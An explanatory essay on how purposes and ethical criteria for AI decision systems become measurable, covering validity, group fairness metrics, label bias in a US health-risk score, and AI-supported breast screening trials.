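# Outcome-based evaluation metrics for AI systems, and how ethical criteria become measurable

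## How a purpose or an ethical criterion becomes a measurement

An outcome-based metric compares the effects of an AI system's decisions on people with the system's purpose. Hospitals use AI systems to choose patients for extra care, welfare offices use them to choose applications to investigate, and insurers use them to set prices and settle claims. Developers usually test such a system on past cases and report how often its answer matched the recorded one. The people affected care about other things, such as whether treatment came in time or the insurer paid their claim. Someone has to make a series of choices to turn "help the sickest patients" or "do not discriminate" into a number that an outsider could check, and much of the debate about evaluating AI is about those choices.

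An insurer might use an AI system to read home insurance claims and decide which ones to pay. The system's purpose is to pay valid claims promptly and refuse invalid ones. In the United Kingdom, much of this is a legal duty. *ICOBS 8.1 Insurers*, a rule of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably.

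The system's performance can be measured in at least four ways. The first is accuracy against labels. A label is the recorded value that developers train a model to predict, or score it against, and here it would probably be what a human claims handler decided at the time. If the handlers were too quick to blame storm damage on wear and tear, a system that repeats their mistake will be scored as accurate. The second is outputs, meaning whatever the system produces, such as a score, a recommendation, or a decision to pay or refuse. The third is outcomes, meaning what then happens to the claimants, including whether the money arrived, how many weeks it took, and whether some of them gave up. The fourth is business results, such as staff hours and money saved. Money saved is an especially doubtful measure, because an insurer saves £5,000 by refusing a £5,000 claim whether the claim is fraudulent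 or honest.

These quantities can differ widely. The FCA's *Home and travel claims handling arrangements* (2025) reviews claims handling at 15 home insurers and 8 travel insurers. It is not specifically about AI, but the same arithmetic would apply to an AI system. In 2024 the home insurers received 118,890 storm claims. They paid 32% and rejected 49%, and customers dropped the remaining 19%. In most of the unsuccessful cases the FCA saw reasons that were valid under the policy terms, so a system trained to copy those decisions might be very accurate. The FCA was still concerned, partly because the figures suggested that customers had not understood the cover they were buying. A count of wrong refusals would also miss the roughly 22,600 claims that customers dropped, because insurers had not refused them.

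### From purpose to threshold

Social scientists have a vocabulary for this problem, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, proposed that computer scientists adopt it. A construct is something one wants to measure but cannot observe directly. One of their examples is socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from things they can record, such as income. Income is then a proxy, an observable quantity used in place of the construct. Choosing income, and a procedure for recording it, is an operationalisation of the construct. Measuring socioeconomic status by income would understate the status of a wealthy artist who earns little. Jacobs and Wallach trace many of the harms discussed in the algorithmic fairness literature to such mismatches between a construct and its operationalisation, and they think computer scientists miss these mismatches because they tend to treat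 the two as the same thing.

Someone must first decide what the claims system is for and whose interests count. This is a value judgement, though the law sets a minimum. Promptness and care also conflict, since an insurer that pays every claim within the hour will soon attract fraudsters.

The next step is to define the construct. "Valid claim" has at least two readings: a claim that the words of the policy cover, or one that a customer could reasonably have expected it to cover. The storm figures look tolerable on one reading and bad on the other. Sometimes the law narrows the choice. British insurers may refuse a consumer's claim because of misrepresentation only if the customer failed to take reasonable care and the insurer can show that it would have declined the contract or offered different terms had it known the truth. Applying this test still takes judgement, but two people could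 apply it separately to the same file and compare their answers.

The evaluator then needs something to observe, such as the handler's original decision. A second opinion from a senior handler who has not seen that decision is better but costs more. Complaints that the insurer upheld are easy to count, but they come only from people who complain. Choosing among these records requires knowing how each one was produced. For example, some insurers use wind speed readings to decide whether there was a storm. One firm in the FCA review looked at how many storm claims it was rejecting, considered that the readings might be inaccurate, and lowered the wind speed it required so that more claims would be considered.

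A metric uses a fixed formula to turn observations into a number, and the formula also involves choices that are easy to miss. Suppose an insurer refuses 50 claims out of 1,000, and 20 of the refusals are mistakes. Then 40% of its refusals are wrong, but if every claim it paid was valid, it wrongly refused only about 2% of valid claims (20 out of 970). Both figures are correct, and the insurer would probably publish the second. Similarly, if an insurer pays 90 claims in 5 days and another 10 in 100 days, the mean is 14.5 days and the median is 5, but a reader couldn't tell from either figure that ten households waited more than three months. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) warns that evaluators who confuse a criterion with its metric can no longer ask whether the metric was appropriate.

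The last choice is the threshold, the value beyond which the system fails or somebody has to investigate. Whether wrongly refusing 2% of valid claims is tolerable depends on what a wrong refusal does to a household and what a second check would cost, so it cannot be settled by statistics alone. Firms seem to be weakest at this step. The FCA found shortcomings in how 12 of its 23 insurers set their limits: some had none for certain metrics, some used ratings such as "high risk" without explaining them, and some borrowed an industry benchmark without checking whether it suited their own customers. A year later the FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), which looked at firms across the financial sector, described one that had thresholds for complaints, file checks and customer retention but could not consistently explain their basis. A better firm started from its own past performance and reviewed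 its targets at least once a year. Past performance is a poor standard if it was bad, which is presumably why the firm had its managers challenge targets that seemed too easy and sometimes set them above anything it had achieved before.

An evaluator can follow all these steps and still measure the wrong thing. The FCA's *Insurance multi firm review outcomes monitoring under consumer duty*, a 2024 study of board papers from 20 larger insurance firms, found that some firms reported how many of their product reviews were overdue. That count shows whether staff finished their reviews on time, but not whether customers got fair value. The boards often heard little about what the reviews had found.

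### Validity and reliability

Two properties decide whether a metric deserves trust. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which the metric measures the construct its users take it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach introduce the difference with a person's height. Each measurement is the true height plus an error:

measured height = true height + error

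Large random errors make a ruler unreliable, but if they are centred on zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true value. Errors that tend in one direction are worse, because repeating the measurement does not remove them. On dating websites, men overstate their height more often than women do, and by more, so a researcher who collected a million profiles would get a very precise but wrong estimate of the height difference between the sexes.

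Jacobs and Wallach focus on one aspect of reliability and seven of construct validity. The table below applies them to one possible metric for the claims system, the share of valid claims that it refuses. A senior handler decides which claims were valid in a second review.

| Aspect | What it concerns | A question for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Same result on repetition, if nothing has changed | Would the senior handler reach the same view of the same file next month? |
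| Face validity | Plausibility | Would people who know the work believe the figure? |
| Content validity | All of the construct, and nothing else | Does the second look include claims that customers dropped? |
| Convergent validity | Agreement with measures already shown to be sound | Do independent reviewers of the same claims find a similar rate? |
| Discriminant validity | Freedom from other constructs | Does the rate really track how well customers write English? |
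| Predictive validity | Ability to predict related facts outside the measure | Do complaints rise where the rate is high? |
| Hypothesis validity | Support for what people already have reason to believe | Is the rate higher when handlers are short of time? |
| Consequential validity | Effects of using the measure | If bonuses depend on the rate, how will managers behave? |

Nobody passes or fails this list as a whole. Construct validity is a matter of degree, and the evidence for it is partly argument.

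Repeating a measurement can reveal that it is faulty. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 on a model that rates teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. The next year he scored 96 on the same kind of model. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much, so the scores probably reflected something else as well. Repeating the calculation would also have exposed a fault in Universal Credit, the British welfare benefit. Its software added up a claimant's wages over a one-month window that began when the person applied. If someone was paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall into a single window, so the person appeared to earn £2,000 a month and received a smaller benefit. If the developers had moved the start of the window by a few days and rerun the calculation, they would have seen the income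 jump.

Evaluators can easily create a false appearance of convergent validity, often by accident. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, which its makers define as being arrested again within two years. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other models that also count arrests, but this agreement wouldn't show whether the scores account for crimes that led to no arrest or for arrests of people who had committed no crime. An insurer that checks its claims model against a second model trained on the same handlers' refusals has the same problem.

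Jacobs and Wallach leave out inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different assessors agree on the same case, because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. It matters for a claims system, though, because the labels are handlers' opinions. If two senior handlers disagree on about one file in ten, an evaluator can conclude little from the difference between 91% and 93% accuracy. The same problem arises when a language model does the grading, a practice that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines with the Jacobs and Wallach framework. One firm in the FCA's 2026 review tried an AI tool for spotting customer letters that might confuse people, and reported that the tool's findings largely matched those of earlier tests with humans. This is evidence of convergent validity, though it rests on a handful of letters.

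Even a simple count of outcomes can be unreliable. British insurers must report the share of claims they accept, and in the FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2024* the rate for home insurance ranged from 50–55% at some firms to 95–100% at others. Some insurers may be more generous, or their products and customers may differ, but the FCA also suspected that firms were recording declined claims in different ways, which would explain part of the gap. The FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2025* gives acceptance rates of 62–71% for home insurance products and 99% for motor, and repeats the warning. Publishing imprecise figures can still be useful, since the FCA reported in September 2026 that its reporting rules had improved transparency and helped competition.

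### Three measures of group fairness

An ethical criterion such as "do not discriminate" goes through the same steps, but its construct is harder to define. Fairness is what philosophers call essentially contested, meaning that people hold different and sometimes incompatible ideas of it, and no observation will show which is right. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish technical disagreements about how to measure a shared idea of fairness from disagreements about values, in which people hold different ideas of fairness. Putting a disagreement about values in mathematical form mostly shuts out the people whom the system affects.

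Most of the measures in use compare groups, often groups that differ in a protected characteristic, meaning a trait such as race or sex by which the law limits differences in treatment. The online guide *Group Fairness Metrics* sorts these measures into three families by the statistic that must be equal across groups. Suppose the insurer has rechecked 200 claims, 100 from each of two groups of customers, and now knows which were valid.

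| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, paid | 72 | 54 |
| Valid, refused | 8 | 6 |
| Invalid, paid | 8 | 16 |
| Invalid, refused | 12 | 24 |
| All claims | 100 | 100 |

G is the group, Y is 1 for a valid claim and 0 for an invalid one, and D is 1 for a decision to pay and 0 for a refusal.

Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

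The insurer paid 72 + 8 = 80 of the 100 claims from group A and 54 + 16 = 70 of the 100 from group B, so parity fails. Parity can be checked without knowing which claims were valid. This makes it easy to measure, but it is also the main complaint against it. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, a decision-maker can satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. For example, an insurer could pay the honest claimants in group A and pay the same percentage of group B, chosen at random.

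Equal error rates require that people whose true status is the same suffer mistakes equally often in each group:

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The insurer refused 8 of the 80 valid claims in group A and 6 of the 60 in group B, which is 10% in both. It paid 8 of the 20 invalid claims in group A and 16 of the 40 in group B, which is 40% in both. By this measure the system treats the two groups equally, and an honest claimant has the same risk of refusal in either.

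Calibration requires that people with the same score have the same average result in each group. For every score s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

This system has only two scores, "pay" and "refuse". Of the 20 refused claims in group A, 8 (40%) were valid, compared with 6 of the 30 (20%) in group B. Among the paid claims, 90% were valid in group A and 77% in group B. Calibration therefore fails, which matters to whoever handles appeals because a refusal is twice as likely to be wrong if the customer belongs to group A.

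The three answers differ because 80% of group A's claims were valid, compared with only 60% of group B's. When groups differ in this way, an imperfect system generally cannot have both equal error rates and calibration. The argument over COMPAS involved the same conflict. Journalists showed that COMPAS's errors fell more heavily on Black defendants, and the company behind it replied that a high score meant the same risk of rearrest for Black and white defendants. Jacobs and Wallach read this as a dispute over which idea of fairness a court should uphold.

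They also doubt that any such measure can capture fairness fully, since none of them reflects how the groups came to differ or whether the procedure was just. All the figures except those for demographic parity also require knowing which claims were valid, including the refused ones. If the insurer judges validity by its handlers' old decisions, "equal error rates" means only that the system agrees with the handlers equally often in both groups. The table also doesn't record how long payment took, so a valid claim paid in three days and one paid after a year of letters both count as "valid, paid".

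### What researchers have been measuring

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of measures that computing researchers have proposed for checking whether AI systems follow ethical principles. The team took eleven principles from an earlier study of AI ethics guidelines and searched two large computing libraries for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023. The search found 1,677 papers, and the team added 350 by following citations and asking experts. At least two researchers screened each paper, and 257 papers remained, containing 791 measures. For every measure, the team recorded, among other things, the principle it addresses, the part of the system it applies to, any stated criterion for reading the result, and the harm it might indicate. Two researchers coded the first 100 separately and then compared their results. The lead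 author coded most of the rest.

About 90% of the measures fall under four principles: fairness (46%), followed by transparency, privacy and trust. The rest cover other principles, such as dignity and sustainability. About 57% of the measures assess the model and 43% its output (many do both, so the figures overlap), while 25% assess the interaction between users and outputs. Measures of the full system are rare and mostly concern energy use or emissions. Among the fairness measures, 87.5% assess the model or the output.

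Readers of a fairness paper should therefore check what "outcome" means in it. Rismani and colleagues use "outcome distribution" for measures such as the share of loan applications that a system approves in each group, which describes the system's outputs. They found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. None of the papers discussed how its measures might support long-term monitoring. The measures can still be useful, since an unequal refusal rate is a good reason to investigate what happens to the people refused, but they don't replace that investigation.

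Researchers are no better than British insurers at setting thresholds. Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion, and few of those papers discussed where to set the threshold. Exact equality is seldom achievable, so practitioners use rules of thumb. One is that the selection rate of a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate in the most advantaged group. The insurer in the table would pass, because its 70% rate is 87.5% of its 80% rate. Whether it should pass depends on facts about the claimants in group B that the rule does not measure.

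The survey's limited coverage restricts how much one should conclude from it. The team stopped collecting papers in February 2024, well over a year before publication, so the survey misses later work, including most research on AI agents that act for their users. It also covers only peer-reviewed computing papers that tie a measure to an ethical principle. A hospital's trial of a diagnostic system or a regulator's audit of claims would rarely qualify, though such studies are more likely to measure outcomes. Carro and colleagues call this kind of work "impact evaluation" and exclude it from their own framework. It treats the AI system's help as an intervention, usually involves human subjects, and measures the effect in real use.

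### Starting from the place of use

Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) argue in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* that an organisation should describe the setting in which it will use a system, and the results that matter there, before it picks any metric, rather than starting with the metrics it already has. Otherwise, they think, evaluators will credit or blame the model for effects of workload and incentives, rely on proxies that gradually stop reflecting what they were chosen to measure, and approve systems based on numbers with no stable relation to what happens to people.

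Their procedure starts with interviews, workshops and internal documents. A team uses these to list worries in the staff's own words, then names the construct behind each worry and looks for indicators. In their example, an imaginary rail company wants AI to rank job applicants for its control rooms. A manager asks whether the tool saves time or creates rework, which is a question about productivity. Someone else asks who benefits and who takes on new risks, which is a question about fairness and equity. The team also writes down "linking mechanisms", the plausible routes from the system's behaviour to a result. For example, recruiters short of time may trust whoever is at the top of the list. Testing the ranking model alone would not reveal this, so the company would have to watch recruiters at work and record how often they overrule the ranking.

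The claims system also has linking mechanisms. A busy handler may approve the system's refusals without checking them. A claimant who gets a curt automated request for more photographs may give up, and will then be one of the 19%. An insurer that anticipated this would count abandoned claims from the first day and call some of the people who abandoned them.

Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that the case for context specification so far rests on reasoning and an invented example. They have not shown that organisations which follow it make better decisions. They expect difficulties because company documents are often out of date, many organisations lack staff with the necessary skills, and office politics affects what people will say in a workshop. The procedure also does not produce final metrics, so organisations must still make the hard judgement about thresholds.

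British finance offers some indirect support. In its 2026 review, the FCA praises a firm that wrote down, for each main product, what customers should experience when they join, use the service and leave, and could then see where things might go wrong. This is a supervisor's opinion of good practice, not an experimental result. Another firm in the review found that its live chat was confusing customers and agreed on clearer messages and more staff training, but later evidence showed that it was still passing customers from one agent to the next. The FCA had more confidence in firms that later checked whether customers still had to contact them repeatedly about the same problem.

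## A health-risk score that predicted cost instead of need

A well-known mismatch between a concept and how it is measured comes from American health care. Many US hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complicated illnesses. Nurses coordinate these patients' treatment and clinics set aside extra appointments for them, in the hope of catching problems before they become emergencies. The programmes are expensive and places are scarce, so organisations use commercial risk scores to choose the patients. By industry estimates from around 2019, they applied such scores to roughly 200 million people in the US each year.

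Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined how one of the most widely used scores worked at a large academic hospital. They did not name the product, but the NYCLU, a civil liberties group in New York, identified it as Impact Pro, and Senator Ron Wyden (2024) named the developer as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it asked their own doctors to consider the programme for them.

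The score was meant to find people with complex health needs. No database has a column for health need, so the developer trained the model to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. Spending was a convenient label because, as Obermeyer told Scientific American for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, many datasets contain it and it needs no cleaning. It was also defensible, since sicker people cost more on average and the programme was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading scores by how well they predicted cost.

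### The same score checked against cost and against health

The researchers had the score's inputs, label and outputs, as well as the patients' later medical records, which outsiders rarely get to see together. They studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. All had insurance, and the hospital had enrolled them in risk-based contracts between 2013 and 2015. Under such contracts, a hospital takes on some of the financial risk of its patients' care.

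To measure illness independently of the score, the researchers used health records to count each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was supposed to predict. They also collected clinical measurements, such as blood pressure, kidney function and HbA1c, which reflects blood sugar over recent months. Then they compared Black and white patients who had the same score.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than white patients (4.8 versus 3.8). Clinical measurements also showed worse health among Black patients, which is good evidence of convergent validity because a blood test doesn't depend on how a doctor fills in a diagnosis code. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than white patients', and their HbA1c was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier clinical studies, the researchers calculated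 that these gaps imply mortality differences of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

Against spending, the same score looked fine. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If R is the score, C is spending and H is the number of active conditions, the two checks come out as follows, where E means the average:

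E(C | R, Black) ≈ E(C | R, white)

E(H | R, Black) > E(H | R, white)

Both lines are tests of calibration that differ only in the outcome the auditor checks. A test of demographic parity would have been even more reassuring. The score would have seemed to favour Black patients, who made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off.

The two checks disagree because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, by $1,801 a year when the number of chronic conditions is held constant. At the same level of illness, Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers suggest this may be because poorer patients struggle to get to appointments or take time off work even when they are insured, some doctors treat Black patients differently, and many Black patients have good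 historical reasons to distrust the health system. Black patients in the sample still cost more on average than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540 a year), because they were considerably sicker. An earlier abstract on the same research, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), describes greater illness and lower spending at the same level of illness as opposing effects. The first partly hides the second from anyone who looks only at averages.

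### Two patients with equal need

Suppose Ann and Beth each have four chronic conditions. Ann lives near her clinic and can take time off for appointments, so her care costs about $2,000 a year per condition. Beth has the same insurance, but she works shifts and lives two bus rides away. She misses check-ups and never sees the specialist, and her care costs about $1,600 per condition. A perfect model of spending would predict $8,000 for Ann and $6,400 for Beth. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of $8,000 or more, only Ann gets a nurse, although Beth arguably needs the help more.

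Beth would qualify only after developing a fifth condition. She and Ann would then have the same score and the same spending, so an auditor who checked the score against cost would find nothing wrong. Counting their conditions would show a difference, since Beth would have five and Ann four, which is close to the gap at the hospital. A more accurate model would not help Beth, because the current one already predicts her spending exactly.

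Obermeyer and colleagues also used a simulation to express the gap in places on the programme. They took the white patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

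This often-quoted figure is better read as a measure of how large the gap was than as a forecast of what a fairer score would achieve. The simulation uses the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which could not be known in advance, and it never swaps in a sicker white patient from below the cutoff.

### Changing the label

For a more realistic estimate, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they predicted, which was total spending, "avoidable" spending (on emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

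| Label | Their share of all spending | Their share of avoidable spending | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform similarly by the usual standards of prediction, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first model to the last. The column for avoidable spending matters most to a hospital that wants to save money, because the programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies and increase spending on services such as primary care. The model trained on chronic conditions captures almost as much avoidable spending as the one trained on total cost (18.2% against 18.7%), so even a hospital that only wanted to save money would have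 little reason to prefer total spending as the label.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

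Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". According to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, the company said that the cost model was only one of many elements in choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise. The objection is reasonable in principle, because people make the final decision, but the paper's evidence shows that doctors corrected very little of the bias, at least at this hospital. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, at its actual enrolment rates, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health within each band.

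Obermeyer and co-authors later worked with dozens of other organisations, including insurers such as Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call the general problem label choice bias, a mismatch between the "ideal target" an algorithm should predict and the "actual target" it does predict. They contrast it with the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. The oximeter measures the right quantity but does so less accurately in Black patients, probably because its developers calibrated it mostly on white ones. An ordinary accuracy check can catch that fault but not label choice bias, which they describe as far more common. For example, nearly every American emergency department sorts arrivals with an index based partly on expected resource use, which varies with race and insurance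 as well as urgency.

An organisation that cannot replace the label may still be able to improve the inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict future cost, using an artificial version of the hospital's data that the 2019 team had released. One model used all 150 available inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. This is because when two patients have the same illnesses but one spent more last year, the difference helps predict next year's bills but is a poor guide to who is sicker. Adding information usually improves a prediction of the label, but when the label is a biased proxy, it can make the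 prediction of the construct worse.

### What vendors have changed

The publicity had some effect. New York State officials asked UnitedHealth to show that the score did not discriminate. The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) tested its own risk models using the paper's definition of bias. Evolent, another vendor, says it avoids using medical spending as the main label for its models. Phatakwala, who helped develop them, says they predict an "impactable" hospital admission within six months and can count a missing visit as a warning sign instead of evidence of good health.

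Change across the industry seems to have been slower. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that many developers still sold predictors of cost as predictors of "health risks" or "health needs". He proposed that public programmes such as Medicare should pay for an algorithm only if its developer states plainly what it predicts. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) still describe scores that predict future cost or hospital use as typical in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. There appears to be no public account of whether Optum used the new label in its product.

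### Diagnoses also depend on access

Chronic conditions are a better label than cost, but they are still a proxy. A condition appears in the records only if the patient sees a doctor who recognises it and writes it down. If Beth has never had a kidney test, her kidney disease will be missing from the model's data. The playbook acknowledges this, and adds that even blood pressure readings come only from people who attend appointments. The 2019 study may therefore have understated the gap, because the people with the worst access to care probably have the most undiagnosed illness. Avoidable spending has a similar weakness, since some patients don't go to the hospital when they should.

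The playbook recommends comparing several imperfect measures and, where possible, collecting better data. One partner organisation wanted to find diabetics whose blood sugar was out of control. It trained a model to predict a high HbA1c result using only people who had been tested, because training on all patients would have treated everyone without a test as healthy. It then applied the model to everyone and planned to post home testing kits to untested people with high predicted risk. Early results suggested that patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods were overrepresented in this group. The kits would also show whether the model's predictions for untested people were right.

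According to the playbook, no basic check can reveal a badly chosen label, and a person has to decide what the algorithm should predict. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, partly automates this work with a statistic called AEquity. Among high-risk patients, AEquity differed sharply between Black and white patients when the label was total or avoidable cost, but not when it was active chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the difference remained for every label. AEquity can help to choose between candidate labels, but someone still has to propose them, and it cannot detect an illness that nobody has recorded.

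### Need and benefit

Even a perfect measure of need might not identify the right patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the people with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. Benefit is a different construct. For a patient with characteristics x, it is the difference that the programme makes:

benefit(x) = P(bad result | x, without programme) − P(bad result | x, with programme)

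*A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. One patient has a 60% risk of returning to hospital, which a prevention programme would cut by 10 percentage points. Another has a 30% risk, which it would cut by 20 points. A risk score would rank the first patient higher, even though giving 100 places to patients like the second would prevent 20 readmissions, compared with 10 if the places went to patients like the first.

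Sheth and colleagues mention a patient in a coma on a ventilator, whose costs will be enormous but whom a care coordinator can hardly help yet. A patient who has just started insulin may cost far less and benefit much more from a few phone calls.

Nobody can observe how much a programme benefits a single patient, because each patient either joins it or doesn't. Randomised trials can measure the average benefit, and the results for care management are mixed. *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 800 hospital patients in Camden, New Jersey, who used care very heavily, to a well-known programme or to usual care. About 62% of each group were back in hospital within 180 days. Comparing only the enrolled patients before and after the programme would have suggested a drop of 38 percentage points, because people chosen at their worst tend to improve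 anyway. The Camden Coalition, which runs the programme, replied that its patients were more complex than those in other studies and that the trial was too small to show whether some subgroups had benefited.

Researchers have therefore tried to use past records to estimate how much each type of patient would benefit. Marafino and colleagues used data on about 1.6 million stays at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California. Their method, a causal forest, repeatedly divides patients into small groups of similar people and compares those who received a follow-up programme with those who did not. They estimated that choosing patients by predicted benefit could prevent nearly four times as many readmissions as choosing them by risk. This projection assumes that the compared patients were alike in everything that affects readmission, including things the records leave out.

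Sheth and colleagues tried the idea with 9,266 high-risk Medicaid patients in Washington State. From September 2024, one group of clinics ranked patients by predicted benefit while another continued to rank them by risk. The top thirds of the two methods' lists overlapped by only 20.4%, no more than unrelated rankings would. Patients at the clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months than the 187.5 expected without the change.

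Halving hospital use by reordering a list would be remarkable, and there are reasons to doubt it. The clinics were not assigned at random, and all but one of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that provides the service and may profit from the algorithm. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. Staff engaged only 31% of the patients, and the estimated reduction among them was 208.4 visits per 1,000 member-months, which would account for roughly 64 of the overall reduction of 92.4. The rest would have to come from patients the staff did not engage, and it is not obvious how a new ranking could have helped them.

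Choosing between need and benefit is also partly a value judgement. A hospital that ranks patients by benefit will sometimes pass over the sickest because it cannot do much for them, and some people will think that wrong even if it prevents more admissions overall. Measuring benefit also requires choosing a label. Sheth and colleagues' model counts a patient as helped when emergency visits and hospital stays fall. It would miss the benefit to someone with untreated heart failure who never goes to hospital, because her visits cannot fall and may rise if the programme works.

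## Breast screening with AI, judged by cancers missed

Breast screening is meant to find dangerous cancers early enough for treatment to save lives. An AI system that helps read mammograms (breast X-rays) may increase the number of cancers found without improving screening, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding such a cancer, which doctors call overdiagnosis, raises the detection rate and leads to treatment she didn't need.

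Survival after diagnosis can mislead too. Suppose a tumour would cause a lump when a woman is 66 and kill her at 70. If screening finds it at 63 and treatment makes no difference, she still dies at 70, but her survival after diagnosis is seven years instead of four. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* (Webb, Berg and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem, known as lead-time bias, and mentions two trials in which chest X-ray screening found more lung cancers but did not reduce deaths from the disease.

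An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Counting interval cancers comes closer to measuring whether screening achieves its purpose, because they generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, and finding more harmless tumours does not reduce their number.

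The count is still a proxy, and "missed" describes it only loosely. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). The other cancers may have grown after the screening or been invisible on the image, so many interval cancers would occur even with a perfect reader.

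### The MASAI trial

The first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, called MASAI, enrolled 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe its design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. Women had their mammograms as usual, and the hospital's image storage system then randomly assigned each examination to AI-supported or standard reading. Neither the women nor the staff taking the images knew which group an examination was in. The radiologists knew, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read.

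In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination, as is normal in Europe. In the other group, a commercial AI system called Transpara scored the cancer risk of each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For examinations scoring 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were told to read the images without the marks first. Radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

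*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the detection results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results for interval cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
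|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |

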